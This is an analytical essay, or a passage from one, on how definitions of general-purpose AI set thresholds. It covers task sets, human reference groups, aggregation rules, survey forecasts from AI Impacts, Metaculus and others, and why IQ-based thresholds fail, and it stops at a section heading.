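# Defining general-purpose AI capability: human-relative thresholds and graded measures

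## Threshold, capability and generality: the basic notions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do a broad range of tasks well. People who use the term disagree about how broad the range must be and how well the system must perform, though most set the required level of performance by comparison with humans.

The disagreement matters in practice. Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated their contract in October 2025. According to Béchard (2025) in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Microsoft was to keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and a panel of experts was to verify the declaration. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by September 2026 OpenAI was suggesting that AGI might have arrived with its new model, Astra.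 To verify such a claim, a panel needs a threshold, meaning a stated level on some measure above which a system counts as having general capability.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud about the military consequences of molecular manufacturing. He meant AI systems "that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He cared about whether such systems could replace humans in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or have any competence that the job did not require.

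The term spread from a different source. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and had no good title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for Goertzel, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the statistical factor psychologists use to account for the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work.

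The new name was a criticism of the field's direction. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem proving. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that the term caught on among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had drawn their colleagues away from the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told the magazine that the term was "a pejorative". It divided the field into people doing meaningful work and everybody else, although some of the "narrow" work, including game playing, later helped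 advance machine intelligence.

Gubrud's definition sets the threshold at the human brain. In the book, Pennachin and Goertzel instead described a program that controls itself and can solve varied complex problems in varied domains, without specifying the number of domains or the standard of performance. Their definition doesn't help a panel that has to answer yes or no, but it was reasonable enough for a research programme. In the introduction to a 2012 volume on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel still counted the precise definition of AGI among the field's subjects of study.

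### The five parts of a threshold

Suppose someone proposes, as the test of AGI, that a system be "better than the average human at cognitive tasks". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden parameters in that phrase: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a parallel complaint about "human-level intelligence" and points to one more gap, the lack of any agreed way to combine a person's or a machine's many abilities into one result. There is also the mark that the system has to reach on each task, which the word "better" leaves vague. So a threshold has five parts:

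- a set of tasks;
- a reference group, meaning the people whose performance sets the standard;
- a pass mark for each task;
- an aggregation rule, which turns many results into one verdict;
- test conditions, such as tools, time and cost.

All five are present even when unstated, because nobody can run the test without settling each one. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that tests AI systems, gives this working definition: AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last for months. The tasks are non-physical work. Experts are the reference group and their level is the pass mark, but experts vary, and METR does not choose between the median expert and the best. The aggregation rule is "the vast majority", with no figure attached. The definition does not specify cost, tools or permitted help, but it is still more explicit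 than most.

**Tasks.** A tester cannot set every possible task, so a benchmark uses a fixed collection of problems, with a rule for scoring the answers, to represent the full set. Researchers disagree about what the full set is. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction he last updated in February 2026, separates four readings of "general": a system that can solve all problems, one that can solve all the problems humans can solve, one that can solve all computable problems, and one that can *try* to solve any problem someone can represent to it. He knows of no AGI project that has aimed at the first. Only the second uses people as the standard, and Wang thinks many current disputes over language models stem from it.

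The range of tasks can also change without anyone announcing it. Burnell and colleagues omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote Gubrud's definition, which widens it to systems usable in almost any phase of any kind of operation. Mitchell describes a larger shift in the other direction. Once it was clear that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and kept only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

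A benchmark must also fairly sample the range of tasks it is meant to represent. Mitchell warns about exams written for people, such as the bar exam. A person who passes can usually do much that the exam does not test. A machine with the same score may have reproduced material from its training data, in which case the score is not evidence of those wider abilities.

**Reference group and pass mark.** A human-relative pass mark is commonly expressed as a percentile, the share of the reference group that the system outperforms. A system at the 80th percentile does better than 80% of the group, and the 50th percentile is the median. A percentile is meaningful only if the group is specified. For example, a score of 70 points on a coding benchmark might put a system at the 80th percentile of randomly chosen adults but only the 30th percentile of working programmers. Burnell and colleagues propose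 sampling adults with at least an upper secondary education, in proportion to the population. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses well-educated individuals as its standard and excludes their combined knowledge.

Percentiles have two limitations. They stop at the top of the human range, so a machine slightly faster than the best human calculator gets the same mark as one a million times faster. They are also ranks, so equal steps in percentile can represent very unequal steps in performance. If human scores follow a bell curve, the score gap between the 89th and 99th percentiles is more than four times the gap between the 45th and 55th, which is a quarter of a standard deviation.

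**Test conditions.** Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to be tested with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. This is difficult because a language model rarely works alone. It usually runs inside a harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and inputs during a test. Burnell and colleagues advise against removing the harness to test the bare model, partly because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and the components may not be separable, and partly because the result would reveal little about the system people actually use. They acknowledge that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. An employer may accept this, whereas a psychologist would want to test the person without the calculator.

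Time and repetition matter as well. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, and that the same system can give very different results on the same task from one attempt to the next. A system that succeeds on 30 per cent of attempts has about an 83 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.7⁵) if the rules allow five independent attempts and count the best.

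Google DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" grades systems on a scale from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". But according to Scientific American, it did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish human baselines for comparison.

### One system under four rules

The aggregation rule deserves a worked case, since it can reverse a verdict when everyone agrees on the results. Let a system take eight tests, A to H, under fixed conditions and against one fixed reference group. Its percentiles are:

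| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 99 | 97 | 95 | 92 | 80 | 60 | 45 | 10 |

Four rules that people might plausibly propose give these results:

| Rule | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least the median on all tasks | G and H fall below 50 | Fails |
| At least the median on most tasks | 6 of 8 reach 50 | Passes |
| Mean percentile | 578 ÷ 8 = 72.25 | 72; passes if the mark is 72 or lower |
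| At least the 90th percentile on most tasks | 4 of 8 reach 90, exactly half | Fails |

The system fails the last rule only because "most" means more than half. It would have passed if the rule had said "at least half". Small changes to the benchmark or the harness would also let it pass. If task H were removed, the system would reach the 90th percentile on four tasks out of seven, which is most of them. If H stayed but a better harness lifted task E from the 80th to the 90th percentile, the system would pass with five of eight, even though the model inside it was the same. The first rule is less sensitive to such changes. To pass it, the system would need a better result on both G and H, unless those tasks were deleted.

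The mean, by contrast, lets strength on some tasks offset weakness on others. A second system at the 72nd percentile on every task would have almost the same mean as the first. It would pass the median test on all eight tasks but not reach the 90th percentile on any. Someone choosing between the two for a job that includes task H could not tell them apart by their means.

The first system has what researchers call a jagged profile, with results far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median in even one broad mental faculty to struggle in at least some real-world settings, so low scores matter even when others are very high. Béchard objects that the profile looks jagged partly because humans are the standard. This objection has some merit, because the human median is at the 50th percentile on every task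 by definition, which makes the human profile flat. If pocket calculators were the standard, the human profile would be very jagged. The objection does not matter to someone who needs task H done, but it is a good reason not to treat the flat human profile as evidence that human ability is even.

### Capability and generality

The range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them are separate quantities, but definitions of AGI often conflate them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares two recent schemes for grading generality. One uses the system's minimum performance across tasks, and the other uses the number and diversity of tasks it has mastered.

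A system's capability is the difficulty of the tasks it can do. Its generality is how evenly it succeeds across all kinds of task up to a given difficulty.

A test might cover five kinds of problem (arithmetic, drawing, cooking, navigation and conversation), with one problem at each of five levels of difficulty, making 25 in all. A savant, a person with extraordinary skill in a small area and little outside it, solves only the arithmetic and drawing problems, but at every level. A modest all-rounder solves only the two easiest levels of all five kinds. Each solves 10 problems, so their average scores across the five kinds are the same. The savant can solve harder problems than the all-rounder, but not even the easiest cooking problem. The all-rounder is much more general because he can solve every kind of problem up to level two.

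Machines show the same contrast. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, because from then on people could ask them for an open-ended range of things. Anyone who also requires a high level of performance will reject that conclusion. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Goertzel agrees, and calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

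Some psychologists doubt that there is any generality to measure. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, tells Scientific American. She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but, for related reasons, plan badly. Pennachin and Goertzel agree with much of this. They write that human intelligence is "not all that general"; most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is set in a familiar social situation. Goertzel claims, however, that some systems are more general than others, even though no real system is totally general. That comparison is enough for a measure, provided that the range of tasks is fixed, and Goertzel has published a formal definition that separates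 generality from degree of intelligence.

The eight percentiles above do not yet amount to such a measure, because a percentile ranks the system among people but does not show how hard the task was. If nearly every adult does H perfectly, a single mistake could put the system at the 10th percentile even though it can do almost the whole task. If H is hard for everyone, a system at the 10th percentile might be able to do almost none of it.

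## Human performance on all tasks

The strictest definitions require a machine to match people on everything they do, or nearly everything. Nobody can list everything people do, so most of these definitions start from paid work, which employers and governments have already sorted into jobs and tasks.

### The employment test and the OpenAI Charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a leading figure in early AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints the passage. AI programs pass the employment test if they can "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson gave a sample of 22 jobs, including computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper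 and marriage counsellor. They came from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs according to his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). His reply to colleagues who might protest that nobody will ever automate all of these jobs was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of them.

Nilsson sets a lower pass mark than most later definitions, since the machine's work need only be acceptable. The fraction also gives partial credit. About eight of the 22 jobs are mainly manual, and a system that could do only the other fourteen would score 64%, well short of all the jobs. But Nilsson also wrote in the same article that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated", and a system at 64% might meet that looser requirement.

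*What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Nilsson first wrote of machines performing the jobs but later required only the capability to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI judged the employment test the hardest of the four it compared. The others were fooling judges in conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house and earning a university degree.

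The best-known descendant of Nilsson's test is in OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The systems must outperform people, not just do acceptable work as in Nilsson's test, and must do so with little supervision. However, they need to cover only "most" of the work, and the Charter does not specify how to measure that share. Suppose an economy has 60 cleaners who earn $30,000 a year each, and 40 people in three office occupations who earn $90,000 each. AI systems outperform all the office workers but cannot clean. The office jobs make up three of the four occupations and earn two thirds of all wages ($3.6 million of $5.4 million), but they employ only 40% of the workers. This economy has AGI if "most" means most occupations or most wages, but not if it means most workers.

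OpenAI has not always repeated the definition when stating its aim. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the company's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but does not define AGI.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses a stricter wording. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That sentence appeared in the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and again in the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 survey also defined "full automation of labor" as the point when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Under both definitions,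 respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

The words "more cheaply" add a condition that Nilsson's and OpenAI's definitions do not have. Suppose a paralegal takes an hour to review a contract and costs $50, while a machine does it better but uses $200 of computing. The task counts towards the Charter's "most" but not towards HLMI. If the price of computing fell to a fifth, the machine would cost $40 and the task would count towards HLMI, although the machine was no more capable. The cost condition is useful for forecasting wages and employment, because employers compare costs, but it makes HLMI less suitable for measuring what machines can do.

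*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a milder version, which requires machines to be "collectively" able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks are those in the Occupational Information Network, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. This definition specifies most of what the Charter leaves open, including the list of tasks, the share machines must be able to do, the people they are compared with and the year.

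Machines could do a high share of tasks but a very low share of occupations. If every occupation consists of 20 tasks and machines can do 19 of them, they can do 95% of all tasks but no complete occupation. They would easily meet the 2019 definition, though every job would still need a person. The two ways of counting agree only when a definition requires every task or every occupation, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation made up of those tasks.

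### Fixed tests and top professionals

Metaculus, a website on which members of the public forecast events, has to decide at some point whether an event has happened, so its two main AGI questions name particular tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system must do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs;
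- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance test;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, from less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, about the "first general AI system", also has four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as an AI. Given suitable robotic hardware, it must assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. On a large collection of exam questions in many subjects, it must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject.

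These questions are far easier to settle than whether a machine can do "every task", but a machine could pass all eight tests and still be unable to run a hotel. Some conditions also have little to do with ability. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten past SAT papers in training data, and a model trained on much of the web probably exceeds that limit.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records. Its 2026 paper, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also defines AGI by occupations, requiring it to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition excludes roofers and dishwashers, but its standard for the remaining occupations is far higher than Nilsson's "acceptable".

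| Definition | How much | Of what | Physical work | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | A fraction, ideally all | Jobs | Included | Acceptable work |
| OpenAI Charter | Most | Work, by economic value | Not excluded | Outperforms humans |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every | Tasks | Not excluded | Better and cheaper than workers |
| Full automation of labour | All | Occupations | Not excluded | Better and cheaper than workers |
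| 2019 survey | Over 90% | Listed job tasks | Not excluded | Better than the median paid worker |
| Metaculus, weakly general | All four | Named tests | None | Set test by test |
| Metaculus, general | All four | Named tests | One assembly task | Set test by test |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Every | Occupations | Mainly physical ones left out | 90th-percentile professional |

### How far the wording moves forecasts

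In every AI Impacts survey, researchers have forecast that full automation of labour will arrive decades later than HLMI. Yet it should arrive no later, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
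| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, as reported by Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey had 1,580 respondents, about 10% of the researchers invited.

In the 2023 survey, each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%, so none of these dates is the median respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. But the gap between HLMI and full automation is much too wide to be an accident of curve-fitting, and it has appeared in four surveys. Most of the gap arises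 late in the forecasts. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, only ten years apart.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or taken full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, despite being instructed otherwise.

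The answers about the last occupation count somewhat against the explanation from physical work. If respondents saw manual skill as the main obstacle, many of them should have named building trades and cleaning. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Whatever the cause, at least one of the two dates is a poor guide to what researchers believe about machines that can do everything.

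The form of the question affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, half the respondents named the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and their 50% date was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by a given year, and their 50% date was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight throughout, so this effect cannot explain the gap between HLMI and full automation.

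In Metaculus's July 2026 list of questions, the median dates for the two AGI questions were a little over four years apart. The median was August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general system, from about 1,900. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of prediction.

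The Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Someone who accepts both that figure and the conditional median of 2050 gives AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. Strictly, the 80% is the chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The Institute reworded an earlier result for this reason, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the survey panel. That result, 23%, was the average expert's guess at the share of panellists who would say that rapid progress had occurred, but it had looked like the probability of such progress.

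Wording does not explain all the differences between these dates. The Institute's definition leaves out mainly physical occupations, which should make the date earlier, yet its experts' median is eight years later than the AI Impacts date for every task. Its higher pass mark may explain some of that gap, but the respondents also differ. The Institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers, AI Impacts surveys people who publish at machine-learning conferences, and Metaculus accepts forecasts from anyone. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives an older example of uneven sampling, a well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of the 170 people who answered it, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most cited authors in AI. The conference group was also the most likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence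 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that both the wording and the choice of respondents can affect results.

Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that can do "a wide range" of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that such systems already existed, and the median answer was three to five years away. The looser definition probably explains much of the difference from 2042, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the small sample and the timing, almost two years after the last AI Impacts survey. The comparison within a single AI Impacts survey is much better evidence, because both questions went to researchers from the same pool at the same time.

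### How many people would pass

No living person could do every job on Nilsson's list, let alone do each one better than the people who do it professionally. Critics therefore conclude that "all tasks" cannot be the standard for human-level intelligence.

The objection holds even with a much lower pass mark. Suppose a test has ten tasks, and the pass mark on each is the median adult's score. Half of adults pass any one task. If scores on different tasks are independent, the share who pass all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

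Real scores on mental tasks are correlated, as the g factor reflects. Suppose instead that the scores are jointly normal and every pair of tasks correlates at 0.5. One can then write each score as the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, a general part G, which is the same for all of a person's tasks, and a specific part S, which differs from task to task. With the median set at zero, the person passes a task when G + S > 0, or −G < S. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, −G has the same distribution as each S. Passing all ten tasks therefore means that −G is the smallest of eleven independent draws from one distribution, which has a 1 in 11 chance. With 100 tasks, the chance is 1 in 101.

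The same reasoning gives the results for looser rules. −G is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so every number of passes from zero to ten is equally likely.

| Rule | Share who pass if scores are independent | Share who pass if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median on all 10 tasks | 0.1% | 9% |
| Median on at least 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 18% |
| Median on at least 6 of 10 | 38% | 45% |
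| Median on all 100 tasks | less than 1 in 10³⁰ | 1% |

For the skills that jobs require, 0.5 is probably generous, because the years a person spends learning dentistry leave less time for learning to fly a plane. Raising the pass mark quickly excludes everyone. If it were the 90th percentile on each of ten independent tasks, one person in ten billion would pass, and the world has only about eight billion people.

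Defenders of the strict standard reply that it refers to humanity as a whole. Nilsson's retort that "humans do all of those things" is true in this sense, because humanity divides the work among billions of specialists. AI Impacts likewise compares machines as a group with workers as a group, so no single machine has to do every job, and it doesn't matter that no single worker could. A weakness of this reply is that a thousand separate programs, each good at one occupation, would meet the definition of full automation of labour, although none of them would be general. To avoid this, Nilsson argued for "educable" systems that can learn any of the jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each. The Metaculus questions avoid it by requiring one system to pass every test.

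MIRI concedes that the employment test is a bit "unfair", and responds by considering what a person could learn rather than what they can already do. It suggests that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly every vocational exam if they spent a lifetime training for each one. A machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could do all that training itself. This describes generality better than a list of accomplishments does, but it requires a different test that measures how quickly a system learns a job it has never done.

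The high standard, which requires all the tasks, also has a practical use. It is needed to tell when human labour will stop being necessary, even though no individual could meet it. In the earlier example, where machines could do 19 of the 20 tasks in every job, employers would still need people for the remaining task. If the tasks take equal time, one worker could do that task for 20 jobs. Employment might fall a great deal, or demand might grow and absorb the workers.

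So the objection is a good reason to reject the label "human-level", if that means the level of a person, but it does not affect the forecast of full labour substitution.

### Who chooses the tasks

A rule that covers "all tasks" also needs a list of them, and no list is complete. A critic can refute the claim that a system does everything by finding one task on which it fails, and no one can finish proving the claim because people keep inventing new tasks.

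Testing a random sample of tasks can limit how many failures a fixed list is likely to contain, but it can't show that there are none. If a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random from the list, it probably fails fewer than 1% of the tasks on the list, because a system that failed 1% would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). On a list of 1,500 tasks, 1% is still 15 tasks. The calculation works only for a random draw; if the claimant picks the 300 tasks, passing them all is no evidence about the rest.

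A claimant can also change which tasks are on the list by adding small qualifying phrases. "Economically valuable" covers a home health aide but leaves out a daughter who does the same things for her father without pay. "Non-physical" removes the jobs that robots do worst. Jury service is the example given for the exemption of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, but the exemption could also cover marriage counselling, a job in Nilsson's sample, because many couples would say that they want a human counsellor. Read generously, the exemption could remove a good part of the care and service work in the economy.

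Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also determines when it counts as having arrived, which can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. He thinks a definition can be sound even if its author profits from it, but that it still deserves suspicion, as would a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. An expert panel of the kind in Microsoft and OpenAI's contract only partly addresses this worry, because it can check whether a system meets the definition but may have no say in the definition itself. Aguilera Briones also finds that success on many cognitive tasks does not settle whether a system meets the economic definitions without evidence that machines can actually substitute for labour.

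A definition can guard against a choice of tasks that favors machines by using a list made for another purpose. Nilsson used America's Job Bank, and the 2019 survey used the Occupational Information Network. But these lists describe work as people currently do it, so they change as work changes. The Occupational Information Network publishes a file of its revisions, and in May 2025 it added "drone or robotic technology" to a logistics task about evaluating technologies that make transport more efficient. A definition tied to the current list would change with every revision, and one tied to the 2019 list would eventually test machines on jobs that nobody does any more.

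## The choice of human, from the average adult to the high-IQ reference

To set a standard for AGI, a definition must name both the tasks and the people whose performance a machine has to match. Definitions mostly use one of four references: the average adult, the skilled professional, the top expert in each field, or a single exceptional individual. How these rank in difficulty depends on the task. The average English-speaking adult knows little or no German, so almost any translation program would do better at translating a German contract into English. A professional legal translator is hard to match, and the best legal translator alive is harder still. But an exceptional individual, such as a Nobel laureate in physics, may translate German no better than the average adult.

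### What each reference group is for

The average adult suits claims about people in general. It is a sensible standard for things nearly everyone learns, such as following a conversation, but a very weak one for anything that takes training. It also depends on where the tester looks for adults, because schooling differs so much between countries. The comparison is definite if the tester samples adults from a named population and tests them under stated conditions. *The Relativity of AGI* therefore goes too far when it concludes, from differences such as culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, that "human-level intelligence" is only a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. Its criticism does apply to most definitions, because they leave out the population and the conditions.

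The skilled professional is the natural standard for forecasting employment, because the machine would replace that person. Test conditions differ from working conditions mainly in effort and tools. A lawyer who reviews contracts for a researcher's small flat fee may work less carefully than one who could lose a client, and each careless mistake lowers the pass mark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares testing a tool-using AI model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. By the same reasoning, the lawyer should have her legal databases. If she may also use a language model, the machine has to beat a person with AI help, and the pass mark rises with every new model.

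Comparing machines with top experts helps in judging whether they could extend human knowledge. But no living person could match the top expert in every field, and a standard that requires this is stricter in fields with more specialists. If ability in two fields follows the same bell curve, the best of 50 specialists will typically be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average specialist, and the best of a million about 4.9. Matching the top expert is therefore much harder in programming than in the study of an obscure language.

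The best-known definition that refers to an exceptional individual comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. According to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace,’* (2024), he prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI and defines it by six properties. The first is intelligence. Amodei repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the system must be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.

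This wording has two readings. On the weaker reading, the machine has to beat a single laureate in each field. If that laureate is a chemist who writes clumsy prose and cannot program, the machine needs very little skill in writing or programming. On the stronger reading, the machine has to exceed the Nobel standard in each field, which makes the reference a composite of experts again. Amodei presumably means the stronger reading, though there is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering. He also doesn't specify which fields are relevant or how many count as "most".

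He wants to describe a level of AI that "raises civilizational concerns", and whether AI does so depends only partly on how a single copy ranks against humans. Fortune (2026) reports that he predicts computing clusters will be able to run millions of copies by about 2027, each at superhuman speed, and that he pictures a "country" with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel laureates. A million fast copies of a competent engineer might change an economy more than one copy of a laureate.

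| Reference group | Suits | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Comparisons with people in general | Country, age, schooling, and how to treat skills most adults never learn |
| Skilled professional | Forecasts of which work employers could automate | Experience, effort, tools |
| Top expert in each field | Judging whether machines could extend knowledge | Number of fields, how to rank experts |
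| Exceptional individual | Describing one very able mind | Which person, and how good outside their own field |

### How an IQ score works

IQ seems to offer a way to specify an exceptional individual without naming anyone. According to MIT Technology Review (2015), an IQ test consists of a set of questions and a database of earlier results, and test-makers have to produce both separately for different age groups.

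IQ stands for "intelligence quotient" and was originally calculated as a quotient. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) give the old formula in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* as mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A 12-year-old who performs like a typical 14-year-old has an IQ of 14/12 × 100, or 117. The formula fails for adults, because a 60-year-old who performs like a typical 30-year-old does not have half the normal intelligence.

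A modern adult IQ score is a rank within an age group. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) describes the scale, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In effect, the psychologist finds the share of the age group that did worse, converts it to a number of standard deviations above the mean (z), and reports 100 + 15z. Someone who did better than 97.7% of the group is two standard deviations above the mean, so their IQ is 130.

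| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | How many people score this high |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |

The higher rows depend more on the assumed curve than on data. In a trial of 2,000 people, about three should score 145 or more, and probably nobody will reach 160. Question difficulty is also relative to people, since test-makers measure it by the percentage of test-takers who get each question right.

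### Why "IQ 1000" has no meaning

A few people have proposed defining AI by an IQ figure. The computer scientist Dimiter Dobrev counts as AI "any program whose IQ is above the chosen value", but his "IQ" is a score on his own test, not a rank among people. An online poll, *How should AI Superintelligence be defined, in terms of IQ?*, uses IQ more literally and offers 200, 250, 460 and 2280 as possible thresholds for superintelligence. The last is ten times the highest IQ that its author believes anyone has recorded. The author remarks that most of the literature does not put a number on superintelligence.

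One commenter replied that doubling an IQ is "dimensionally invalid", and a change of scale shows why. The IQ scale's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If test-makers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, an IQ of 70 would become 300 and an IQ of 140 would become 767. With the same test answers, the second person's score would then be more than two and a half times the first person's, instead of twice.

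Like a percentile, an IQ depends on the comparison group. Suppose people get 50 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Someone with 60 right answers has an IQ of 115. If schools improve and the next generation averages 60, the same number of right answers gives an IQ of 100.

An IQ of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in 10⁷⁸⁴ scores that high, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. Under the old quotient, a 30-year-old with an IQ of 1000 would need a mental age of 300. A tester cannot use either formula to determine which problems a machine with an IQ of 1000 could solve that a machine with an IQ of 900 could not. The top rank among eight billion people corresponds to an IQ of about 195, so every number in the poll is above the top of the human ranking.

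The poll's author defends the idea by comparing IQ with horsepower, which engineers use for engines far stronger than any horse. But horsepower measures work per unit of time, so 500 horsepower is 500 times as much as one, and the power of two engines can be added together. IQ scores can't be added this way, so two people with IQs of 100 are not equivalent to one with an IQ of 200.

### Why IQ predicts other abilities in people

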